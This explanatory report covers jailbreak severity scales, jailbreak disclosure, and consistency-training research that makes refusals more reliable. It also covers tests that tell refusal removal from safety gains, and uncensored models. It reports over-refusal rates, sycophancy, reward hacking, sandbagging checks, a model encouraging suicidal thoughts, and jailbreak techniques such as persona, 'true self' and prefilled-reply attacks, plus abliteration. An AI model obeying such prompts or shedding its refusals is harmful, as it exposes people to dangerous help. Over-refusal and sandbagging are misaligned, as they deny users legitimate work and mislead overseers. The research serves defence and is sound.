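Both new scales cover only cybersecurity. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes the Forum's framework as a way to rate attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's scale does not rate a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon, and its draft also excludes techniques that reveal a system prompt. Anthropic's cyber classifiers do not cover fraud or cryptocurrency theft, although separate classifiers block some of the excluded uses. A cyber rating reflects only part of the danger of a technique that works for both cyberattacks and biological weapons.

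0DIN's scale has wider coverage, including illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations, according to *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026). But the fidelity part of its score measures how much prohibited content a model produces, not how useful that content would be.

Extending capability gain to weapons would require a different way of judging results as well as new tasks. A tester can run exploit code against a test system to see whether it works, then try the same task with other tools. Instructions for a pathogen have no equally quick and safe test, so raters would have to rely much more on expert opinion.

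The scales also leave out benefits to defenders. Moussouris's main argument was that Fable 5 helps people repair software, but neither scale has a component for this. The omission makes sense when the aim is to measure danger to others, but readers cannot tell from a rating whether blocking a technique is worth the burden on legitimate users.

### How disclosure affects the ratings

Raters can only score the jailbreaks they hear about, and researchers often have no good way to report one. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude them from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest in the subject, since both find jailbreaks and Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models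 for developers. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Researchers cannot see the scoring rules and need permission to discuss their findings. Anthropic requires this permission even after it has fixed the problem. It is also unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Outsiders therefore have little chance of checking a low rating or learning that a jailbreak affects several models.

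Developers also have a reason to underrate these reports, because admitting to a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may further discourage developers from admitting one, since a written record of a risk could help someone prove negligence. These incentives are a good reason for someone other than the developer to check the ratings, though they do not show that any particular rating is wrong.

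Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open, though it does not pay for reports. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected companies and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to pressure after the suspension, and they want Anthropic to offer the same terms for other kinds of harm.

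Publishing a jailbreak can also raise its severity rating directly, even though the model's behaviour is unchanged. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score once it is public. This is a reasonable measure of immediate danger, because more people can use a public method. But a developer cannot be sure that a confidential method is unknown to others, especially if it was easy to find. The Forum bases its low discovery scores on the cost and access needed to find a technique, so it gives less weight to whether one reporter has kept quiet.

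Publication before a fix can also help attackers, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a limited delay instead of permanent secrecy. They want developers to publish their scoring rules and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule that expert only with its leaders' approval, and would include such decisions in its published statistics. In the longer term, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, score them, alert every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and coordinate publication after a fix.

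The proposal is modeled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool still depends on developers choosing to take part. If they did, a clearinghouse could apply one baseline to all the affected models. A company could then no longer call a jailbreak harmless just because the same technique also worked on a competitor's model.

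## How do methods that make a model's behaviour more consistent work?

A developer can train a model against each reported jailbreak, but a new wording may still get past its safeguards. Consistency training addresses this more generally by teaching the model to respond to a request wrapped in jailbreak text as it responds to the plain request. Other methods try to keep a model in the character its developer gave it. Like fine-tuning attacks and weight edits, all these methods change weights or activations, but they aim to make refusals more reliable.

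### What flattery and jailbreaks have in common

Language models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) argue that sycophancy is the same kind of failure as complying with a jailbreak. A model may answer an arithmetic question correctly, but pick a wrong answer when the user says they like it. It may also refuse a harmful request made directly, but comply when the request is part of a story. In both cases the model responds correctly to the plain prompt, but adding text that should make no difference changes its response.

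The developer can therefore use the model's own replies as training data. Otherwise, someone has to write the right answers or take them from another model, and both kinds of data go out of date. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash not to flatter users, using answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they trained it on its own fresh answers instead, it scored 89.1%.

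The developer still has to decide which parts of a prompt are irrelevant. For example, a user's opinion should not affect the answer to a sum, but their age can affect the right answer to a medical question. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to ignore too much.

### Training on replies

The simplest version is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which other researchers had devised to reduce flattery. Irpan and colleagues applied it to jailbreaks in four steps:

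1. Collect harmful requests and wrap each one in several jailbreaks.
2. Send the plain and wrapped requests to the model and save its replies.
3. Keep the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one.
4. Train the model to give the saved refusal in response to the wrapped request.

The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which minimises

−Σ log p(yₜ | wrapped request, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

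Here y is the saved reply to the plain request, yₜ is its t-th token, and θ is the weights. The procedure produced 830 to 1,330 training examples, depending on how often the original model refused, and the researchers trained on them once.

### Training on activations

Activation consistency training (ACT) tries to make the model process the two prompts in the same way. It minimises the average, over layers and tokens, of

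‖h(wrapped; θ) − h(plain; θ₀)‖²

where h is the list of activations at one layer and token, θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ for the weights in training. ACT never specifies a reply. It changes only how the model processes the prompt, on the assumption that the right reply will follow.

Irpan and colleagues first tested that assumption without any training. As Gemma 2 2B processed a question with a suggested wrong answer, they replaced its activations with those from the same question without the suggestion. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Replacing the activations at a single layer raised the rate only to 65%.

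A wrapped prompt is longer than a plain one and most of their tokens do not line up, so ACT compares only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. ACT is less effective against jailbreaks that add text after the request, because the prompts then share very few final tokens.

### Google DeepMind's results

Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both methods on four open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

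| Model | Before | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The methods did about equally well against flattery, and scores on the unmodified questions changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points. The gains were smallest for Gemini, which was already the least prone to flattery.

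BCT worked much better against jailbreaks. The next table shows attack success rates on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, which the researchers wrapped in jailbreaks. Some of these jailbreaks were not in the training data. The table also shows how many harmless requests the models answered when those requests were written to resemble jailbreaks.

| Model | Attack success before | After BCT | After ACT | Harmless answered before | After BCT | After ACT |
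|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 2.1% | 16.9% | 95.2% | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 3.5% | 13.5% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 33.7% | 72.4% | 98.1% | 92.4% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% | 97.1% | 89.4% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

BCT nearly eliminated successful attacks on Gemini, but the model then refused about a quarter of these harmless requests. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests that look harmful, the share it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9%. The sets contain only 105 and 86 requests. Ordinary users rarely send requests like these, so over-refusal in everyday use would be much lower. ACT had less effect on harmless requests, but more than half of the ClearHarm attacks on Gemini still worked.

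The choice of training pairs probably explains much of the over-refusal. Every saved reply was a refusal, so the model never practised answering a harmless request inside the same kind of text. Irpan and colleagues expect adding such examples to help, but they did not test this. They also chose the version of each model that best balanced safety and helpfulness on other test sets. Some settings they rejected had caused less over-refusal but gave weaker protection.

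The advantage of fresh data was less clear for jailbreaks than for flattery. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on refusals from its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, resulted in an attack success rate of 11.2%, but the model still answered 87.5% of the harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. For Gemma 3 4B, training on older refusals reduced the attack success rate to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for BCT. Data from a recent model may work at least as well as the model's own replies.

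### A teacher that receives only the plain request

In BCT, the training replies are fixed before training starts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that models trained this way tend to memorise the wording of the examples. Their version uses two copies of the model. The student receives the wrapped request and writes a reply. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, receives the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's reply. Training then reduces the difference

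δₜ = log p_student(yₜ | wrapped request, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p_teacher(yₜ | plain request, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the student has a 60% chance of beginning its reply with "Sure", and the teacher has a 1% chance. When the student does begin that way, the difference between their log probabilities is log(0.60/0.01), or about 4.1, so training makes that opening less likely. The student writes new replies throughout training, so the corrections apply to the mistakes it currently makes. However, a teacher with shallow safety training might also continue a harmful answer once it had begun, and most of the correction would then apply to the opening tokens.

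The jailbreak experiment used 100 harmful requests for training and another 100 for testing. An automated attack produced wrapped versions of each request. Before training, the attacks succeeded on 32% of the test requests for Qwen3-4B, 38% for Qwen3-8B and 36% for GPT-OSS-20B. In the same order, the rates were 0%, 0% and 1% after on-policy training, and 0%, 4% and 0% after BCT. With 100 test requests, the differences between the methods could easily be due to chance, and a result of 0% is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

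The methods differed more in a harder test, in which Han and colleagues trained an attacking model separately against each defended model, rewarding it for prompts that drew harmful replies. After BCT, the attacker succeeded on about 12% of the test requests against Qwen3-4B and 4% against Qwen3-8B, compared with 0% and 1% after on-policy training. The two methods did about equally well on GPT-OSS-20B. The paper gives three conflicting averages for BCT. According to the abstract, 87% of attacks failed; according to the introduction, 87% succeeded; and according to the results section, 5% succeeded. The figures for individual models are consistent with the 5% average.

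On-policy training also did less damage to other abilities. After BCT on jailbreaks, GPT-OSS-20B scored below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, while the on-policy version kept much of its ability. The BCT model also refused far more harmless requests. Given these losses, its low attack success rate is unimpressive. Part of the damage may come from the training settings. Han and colleagues trained BCT at ten times the learning rate of the on-policy version and went through the same 100 requests five to nine times, whereas Irpan and colleagues used each example once and searched for a suitable learning rate.

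The results for flattery come from much more data, with 14,222 training pairs and 6,000 test pairs. Across three models, the average share of questions on which the model gave the user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with BCT and to 8.1% with on-policy training. GPT-OSS-20B lost 15 to 35 percentage points on the three ability tests after BCT, but no more than about 7 after on-policy training.

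The better results took more computing, because the student has to write new replies at every step. Training three models against jailbreaks took about 16 hours, compared with 0.3 hours for BCT.

Han and colleagues also reversed the arrangement, giving the teacher information that the student lacks. In one example, the teacher's instructions include a warning that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes. The student receives only a parent's request for a snack recipe and has to learn to mention the danger unprompted. This training improved safety warnings in subjects outside the training data, but it also made Llama-3.1-8B somewhat worse at handling harmless questions.

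### Which part of the network should match?

Each layer of a model has two main parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and the MLP, which then transforms the information at each token. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which ACT compares. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) added two methods in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. AttCT makes the attention patterns match, and MLPCT does the same for activations inside the MLP.

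The comparison covered five open models. The first table shows by how many percentage points a user's suggestion of a wrong answer increased the share of questions on which the model chose that answer.

| Model | Before | BCT | ACT | MLPCT | AttCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.0 | 52.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.1 | 41.3 | −0.8 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2 | 18.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
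| Qwen3-4B | 37.8 | 24.2 | −0.2 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.8 | 24.5 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

All three methods that match internal signals nearly eliminated this kind of flattery, while BCT had little effect. But the models mostly learned to ignore suggested answers in multiple-choice questions. In a different test, users state their views, and an unbiased model would agree half the time. After training, agreement stayed between 74% and 93% in every case except BCT on Gemma 3 27B, which reduced it from 92% to 46%.

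The results for jailbreaks were less consistent. This table gives attack success rates on ClearHarm, based on 100 requests.

| Model | Before | BCT | MLPCT | AttCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 51% | 61% | 52% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49% | 51% | 50% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 27% | 36% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6% | 8% | 11% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 34% | 36% | 30% |

AttCT halved the rate for both Gemma models but more than quadrupled it for Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything before training. The same happened to Qwen3-4B on two other sets of requests. ACT's effect is unclear because the paper says the researchers did not test it on jailbreaks, but also lists averages for it that are identical to those for BCT.

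BCT failed here, but in the Google DeepMind study it cut the success rate of attacks on the same two Gemma 3 models from 88.8% to 33.7% and from 76.4% to 11.0%. Gautam and colleagues had much less training data (65 to 175 suitable requests per model), adjusted only a small set of added weights, and used different jailbreaks for training. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so neither study alone shows how well BCT works in general.

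BCT did much better against attacks in which the user supplies the start of the model's reply. It reduced the extra compliance these attacks caused from 52 percentage points to zero on Llama 3.1 8B and from 36 to zero on Gemma 3 27B. Matching activations across the prompt cannot work here, because a token's activations aren't affected by the text after it. The prompt's activations are therefore the same with or without the supplied opening, so there is no difference for the method to remove.

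### Does training against flattery also stop jailbreaks?

If flattery and jailbreaks were a single failure, training against one should reduce the other. Gautam and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B. BCT on jailbreaks reduced flattery to 42% of its original level, but it did not reduce the jailbreaks it was meant to stop. Their success rate on ClearHarm was 49% before the training and 51% after.

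Almost nothing transferred in the other direction. After MLPCT on flattery, the ClearHarm rate was 47%, a change small enough to be due to chance, although the paper describes it as an improvement on jailbreaks. The same training did reduce the effect of supplied openings, from 52 to 34 percentage points. These results suggest that the two failures overlap but need separate training, though they come from one model and one method in each direction.

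Training can also transfer badly when two situations call for different behaviour. The researchers trained the model to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. The main text reports that the model then answered 87% of ClearHarm requests, up from 49%, and suggests it had learned to keep engaging under pressure. But an appendix gives 87% as the refusal rate, which would be a large improvement. The result is not evidence for either conclusion until someone resolves this contradiction.

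### What happened to the attention hypothesis?

Gautam and colleagues tested the idea that jailbreaks work by drawing a model's attention away from the harmful request and towards the text around it. For each of three open models, they placed up to 198 requests inside several jailbreaks and measured the model's attention. The jailbreaks drew attention away from the request by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused, so the shift could not explain why some attacks succeeded.

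In a second experiment, the researchers sampled 100 replies to a single jailbreak prompt from each of three models. In two of the models, a linear probe could predict from activations during the reply whether the model would comply. Switching off selected attention heads reduced compliance with harmful requests and left replies to harmless ones mostly unchanged, but merely weakening the heads had little reliable effect. Some heads do contribute to compliance, but not through the simple diversion of attention that the researchers had proposed.

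Training Gemma 3 4B with ACT, MLPCT or AttCT shifted its activations in similar directions, with cosine similarities of about 0.75 to 0.79 at a middle layer, while BCT's shift was unrelated. Copying a single activation from the ACT version into the original model corrected 78% of the flattering answers that training had fixed. These results are good evidence that ACT, MLPCT and AttCT work in a similar way. They are weaker evidence about BCT, because it had not reduced flattery on this model in the main comparison.

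### Keeping a model in character

Some jailbreaks ask a model to adopt a different character, and long conversations can gradually shift it into one. Developers can respond by training the model's character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models on written principles and on text in which the model reflects on its own character. They report that this shaped the models' character more effectively than restrictive system prompts or directly changing the activations. They trained 11 characters, including a deeply caring one and a malevolent one, so the method can strengthen a harmful character as well as a safe one.

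Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for language models' usual character in their activations. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the models' normal replies. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how close a model is to its usual character. Moving the activations slightly along this axis, away from the usual character, made the models more willing to take on other identities.

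Requests for coding help and practical instructions kept the models near the Assistant end. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature caused them to drift away from it. In one test with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

Lu and colleagues limit this drift with activation capping, which changes the activations only when they leave a normal range. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which reviews the method, defines it using the activations h, a direction v of length 1 along the Assistant Axis, and a threshold τ. One way to write the rule is

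h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·v) × v

If τ is 3 and the activations measure 5 along the axis, nothing changes. If they measure 1, the rule adds 2 units of v to raise them to 3. Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful and bizarre replies, including those to persona-based jailbreaks, without reducing the models' abilities. Capping requires no retraining, but it needs access to the activations every time the model runs.

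BCT can also stop a model from adopting a persona. In another experiment by Gautam and colleagues, a prompt with 32 harmless facts about a notorious person made a Gemma model claim that person's identity 93% of the time. After BCT on facts about Hitler alone, the model adopted none of the 44 identities tested, and using facts about Gandhi instead worked equally well. But the training data included the four questions used in the test, so this result may not carry over to other questions.

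### When the plain reply is wrong

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a wrapped request as it does to the plain one, whether or not that response is right. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 30% of plain requests and 60% of wrapped ones. Perfect consistency would reduce the rate for wrapped requests to 30%, but no lower. If a fine-tuning attack had made the model answer every plain request, consistency training would teach it to answer the wrapped ones too. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by keeping only requests that the model refused in plain form.

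Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on models that already behaved badly. They made 108 flawed models by training faults into open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then applied seven consistency methods. These included BCT, ACT, and methods in which a model revises its own draft or learns from whichever of its replies it rates most likely.

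The methods generally reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. But they all increased flattery more often than they reduced it, with reductions in only 12% to 42% of runs. The flattering models had learned to confirm the user's answer to mathematics problems, whether or not it was right. Africa and Mani propose that consistency training strengthens faults that persist across different wordings and weakens those that appear only under some of them.

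Selecting the highest-scoring of k replies provably increases the share of bad replies if higher-scoring replies are more likely to be bad, and a larger k never reduces that share. For example, suppose half of a model's replies are flattering, half are honest, and the flattering ones always score higher. The best of three replies is then flattering unless all three are honest, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. In the experiments, however, training on the model's own replies without any selection explained much of the improvement in the less stable faults. Selection and revision contributed more to the increase in flattery.

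Methods that stabilise a model's character, such as activation capping, keep it close to its usual behaviour and so also preserve any faults in that behaviour. A developer can check the plain replies before training and discard the bad ones, but the model is then trained to copy any harmful reply that the judge accepts. When Irpan and colleagues labelled 80 borderline replies by hand, they agreed with their automated judge of harmful replies 91% of the time.

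## What tests tell an override from a gain in consistency?

Removing a model's refusals makes its behaviour more consistent. A model that used to refuse a harmful request asked plainly, but answer it inside a story, will now answer both versions. Consistency training also removes this difference, but by teaching the model to refuse both. A test that checks only whether a model treats the two versions alike therefore can't distinguish an override from an improvement in safety.

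### Three rates

Three measurements can distinguish an override from a gain in consistency: the shares of plain harmful requests, wrapped harmful requests and harmless requests that a model answers. The figures below are made up.

| Model | Plain harmful requests answered | Wrapped harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered | Highest possible consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 60% | 97% | 42% |
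| After consistency training | 2% | 5% | 96% | 97% |
| Refusals removed | 97% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Refuses too much | 1% | 1% | 60% | 100% |

Consistency here is the share of harmful requests that the model either answers in both versions or refuses in both. If it answers a share p of the plain requests and w of the wrapped ones, then

consistency ≤ 1 − |w − p|

because it must treat at least |w − p| of the requests differently. By this measure, the model without refusals can score higher than the one after consistency training, and the model that refuses too much can score highest of all.

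The levels of the three rates show differences between the models that the consistency score does not. The model without refusals has a plain rate of 97%, compared with 2% after consistency training. The model that refuses too much has a harmless rate of 60%, compared with 96% after consistency training. The wrapped rate shows that consistency training improved on the ordinary model.

A consistency score can also miss a real improvement. Han and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B gave the same answer with and without a user's suggestion 84.3% of the time before BCT and 84.6% after it. Yet the model gave the wrong answer the user suggested on 16.5% of questions before BCT and 12.9% after it.

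Some differences in the table are much easier to detect than others. A few dozen plain harmful requests are more than enough to tell 2% from 97%, but a drop from 97% to 96% on harmless requests would be statistically significant only with about 2,600 requests per model. The harmless rate can also be hard to measure. When Irpan and colleagues checked difficult replies by hand, they agreed with their automated judge of harmless requests only 79% of the time, less often than with their judge of harmful replies.

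### Can one rate stand in for another?

A model that refuses many harmless requests won't necessarily refuse harmful ones. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models on OR-Bench, a set of harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful. They found almost no correlation between over-refusal and unsafe replies (r = −0.032). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41, but the two rates can still differ widely within individual models.

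| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata, an Indian model, refused two-fifths of the harmless requests and still gave unsafe replies to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen did well on both measures, so a model can give few unsafe replies without refusing many harmless requests.

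A tester could mistake DeepSeek-R1-7B's results for those of a model whose refusals someone had partly removed, but DeepSeek released it this way. Because an override is a change, identifying one requires the rates from before and after, measured with the same requests and judge. Using the same judge matters because Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two judge models gave similar results for over-refusal but often disagreed about unsafe replies.

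### Four questions to ask about a method

Someone classifying a method also needs to know what the change was supposed to achieve and who authorised it. Four questions cover this:

- Which behaviour serves as the reference?
- Who may set that reference?
- Does the model answer more harmful requests or fewer?
- What changes outside the target behaviour?

**The reference** is the behaviour that a method extends to other prompts. In BCT, it is the model's refusal of a plain harmful request. Removing refusals can also be described as making the model consistent, but the reference is then the model's willingness to answer harmless requests, which the method extends to harmful ones.

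Permission to set the reference can depend on a licence. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) removed refusals from several open models and released most of the results, but withheld the versions of Gemma-2-27B because Google's policy for Gemma forbids "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters". The same kind of edit can therefore be clearly permitted for one model and not for another.

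A method is an override if it makes the model answer more of the requests it should refuse under the reference policy, even if the change was authorized. Measuring how often the model answers harmful requests with and without a jailbreak prompt also helps to identify the method, because a jailbreak leaves the rate for plain harmful requests unchanged, while a successful fine-tuning attack usually raises it.

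**Changes outside the target** can make a method unacceptable even when both harmful rates fall. When Han and colleagues used BCT to protect GPT-OSS-20B from jailbreaks, the model's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 62.6% to 3.5%, far below what guessing would give.

The four questions do not reveal intent, since fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident.

### Training that reduces over-refusal

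A developer who corrects over-refusal and an attacker both make the model answer more requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means to stop a running program. Strengthening safety training can make a model refuse such requests because they resemble harmful ones.

*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) describes a way to correct wrongful refusals without training. When a model wrongly refuses, some of its likely next tokens would still begin an answer. The method makes these tokens more likely for harmless requests and makes refusals more likely for malicious ones. On average over five datasets, refusals of harmless requests fell by 10.35%, while refusals of malicious requests rose by 0.13%. This is not an override, because the model answered no more malicious requests overall than before.

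*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models trained on examples giving only the reasons for refusing answered more of the harmless requests that looked harmful than did models trained on explicit statements of refusal. A test of a model trained only on reasons should not search for phrases like "I can't help", because the model may withhold the information without using them. The researchers avoided this problem by instructing human evaluators to count a reply as a refusal if it seemed helpful but left out the core information.

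The harmless rate alone would not distinguish these corrections from an attack, since the model without refusals has the highest harmless rate in the made-up table. Developers should publish the harmful rates alongside it. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99.78% on requests that break Anthropic's rules and refused 0.23% of harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05% of harmless requests, so a later model that returned to that rate would be correcting over-refusal, provided that its score on rule-breaking requests did not fall. Developers should also check the wrapped rate, because a model that is less wary of alarming words might be easier to fool.

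### Versions without refusals that developers keep for testing

Developers keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which answer requests that the released versions refuse. Because a refusal doesn't show whether a model could do a task, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 to test whether the model could run a harmful influence campaign by itself. This version fell well short of the ability needed, and the fully trained model continued to refuse. Anthropic ran the same kind of test on a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1.

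Even these versions need checking for refusals, because a model that holds back would make a dangerous ability look weaker than it is. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of one such check, in which another model read 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities and looked for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low effort. The transcripts came from several versions of Opus 4.6, including a helpful-only one.

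A helpful-only model could have the same three rates as one whose refusals an attacker had removed. But the developer of a helpful-only model has chosen the reference and controls who can use the model. If the developer removed refusals from a finished model, that was an authorised override, and if the model never learned to refuse, there was nothing to override. In either case, someone who stole the weights would have a dangerous model without overriding anything, so the theft would be a failure of security rather than of safety training.

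### Models published as "uncensored"

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report from the security company 10a Labs, defines uncensoring as intentionally removing the safety behaviour that developers train into a model's weights. It counts 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. By this definition, their makers intended an override, but a label on Hugging Face doesn't show that they achieved one.

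As first published, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) reports that 20 modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. The modification had a large effect, but the modified models still refused a fifth of the requests, and the unmodified ones already answered nearly as many. The 20 models came from 8,608 listings found by searching for words that included "roleplay" as well as "uncensored", so some of the listings may be for models whose makers never tried to remove refusals.

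How people use a model does not change this classification, because it doesn't affect whether the model has lost its refusals. It does matter when someone decides whether to allow the model. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that police could use such models to simulate terrorist attacks and that security researchers also have uses for them.

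Commercial models make it harder to decide who sets the reference. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of Mistral Small, which reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests in one test. The change overrides the safety training in Mistral's original model, but the new model behaves as Venice wants. A record of the change should therefore name the policy it overrides.

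### Prompts that promise a "true self"

Some prompts tell a model that its refusals are a mask and invite it to answer as its "true" or more coherent self. Irpan and colleagues published an example of a closely related jailbreak, which tells the model to answer only as an amoral character and never under its own name. After training with either BCT or ACT, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused a request for drug-making instructions wrapped in this prompt.

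In another example, the prompt asked for a boastful character who never turns down a question. The version of Gemini trained with ACT played the character but gave no instructions. Adopting a persona and dropping refusals are therefore separate changes, and a judge should score how much the reply helps, not its voice.

Models learn to refuse late in training, which gives the idea of a true self some basis. But they also learn to answer as an assistant late in training, so the order of training gives no reason to treat an unrestricted character as the real one.

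A tester can measure the three rates with and without the prompt, and doesn't have to settle what a model's true self is. If the model answers 2% of harmful requests without the prompt and 90% with it, the prompt is a jailbreak, even if the replies seem more coherent. If the rates for harmful requests stay the same and the model's answers to harmless questions vary less, the prompt has made the model more consistent without overriding its safety training. As a control, the tester could delete the talk of a true self and keep any instruction not to refuse, to see whether the idea of a true self has any effect.

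### Does "override" assume that the developer is right?

Calling a method an override can seem to imply that the developer's rules are correct. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created a popular tool for removing refusals, rejects that assumption. He told NPR, in a report published by WYSU, that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He has an interest in defending his tool, but the objection doesn't depend on his motives.

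Political censorship shows why the objection matters. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for subjects that several models refuse to discuss. DeepSeek-R1-70B showed patterns consistent with censorship training, including memorised answers that matched the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. R1-1776, a variant from the search company Perplexity, was resistant to this censorship, though a compressed copy still gave some similar refusals. Many people would consider Perplexity's change an improvement, even though it removed refusals.

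A classification can avoid this objection by being descriptive. "This method overrides policy P" means only that the model now answers more of the requests that P requires it to refuse. If DeepSeek's policy requires those political refusals, R1-1776 overrides it while following Perplexity's. Saying this doesn't imply that either policy is good. Likewise, a reader can accept that a method overrides a policy on harmful requests and still think the policy too strict.

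This approach works only if the classifier can determine the policy. Developers also change their policies, and removing a refusal that the current policy no longer requires is an update rather than an override. The classifier should therefore record which version of the policy applies.

If a developer has not published its policy, the model's refusals offer some evidence of it. Rager and colleagues' search method gets a model to reveal which topics it refuses by supplying the beginning of its reply. On Tulu-3-8B, whose safety data are public, the method found 31 of 36 refused topics within 1,000 prompts. But refusals can be mistakes. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that the reply might be discriminatory. Meta is very unlikely to have intended this, so correcting it would not override Meta's policy.

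The three rates measure how much a model will help with harmful requests, but neither they nor a descriptive label can settle who should set the policy or have access to the model. Weidmann also argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent. Developers already keep such models in the form of helpful-only versions. They can reply that they need these versions to test for danger, and that releasing them would give everyone the abilities that safety training is meant to withhold.
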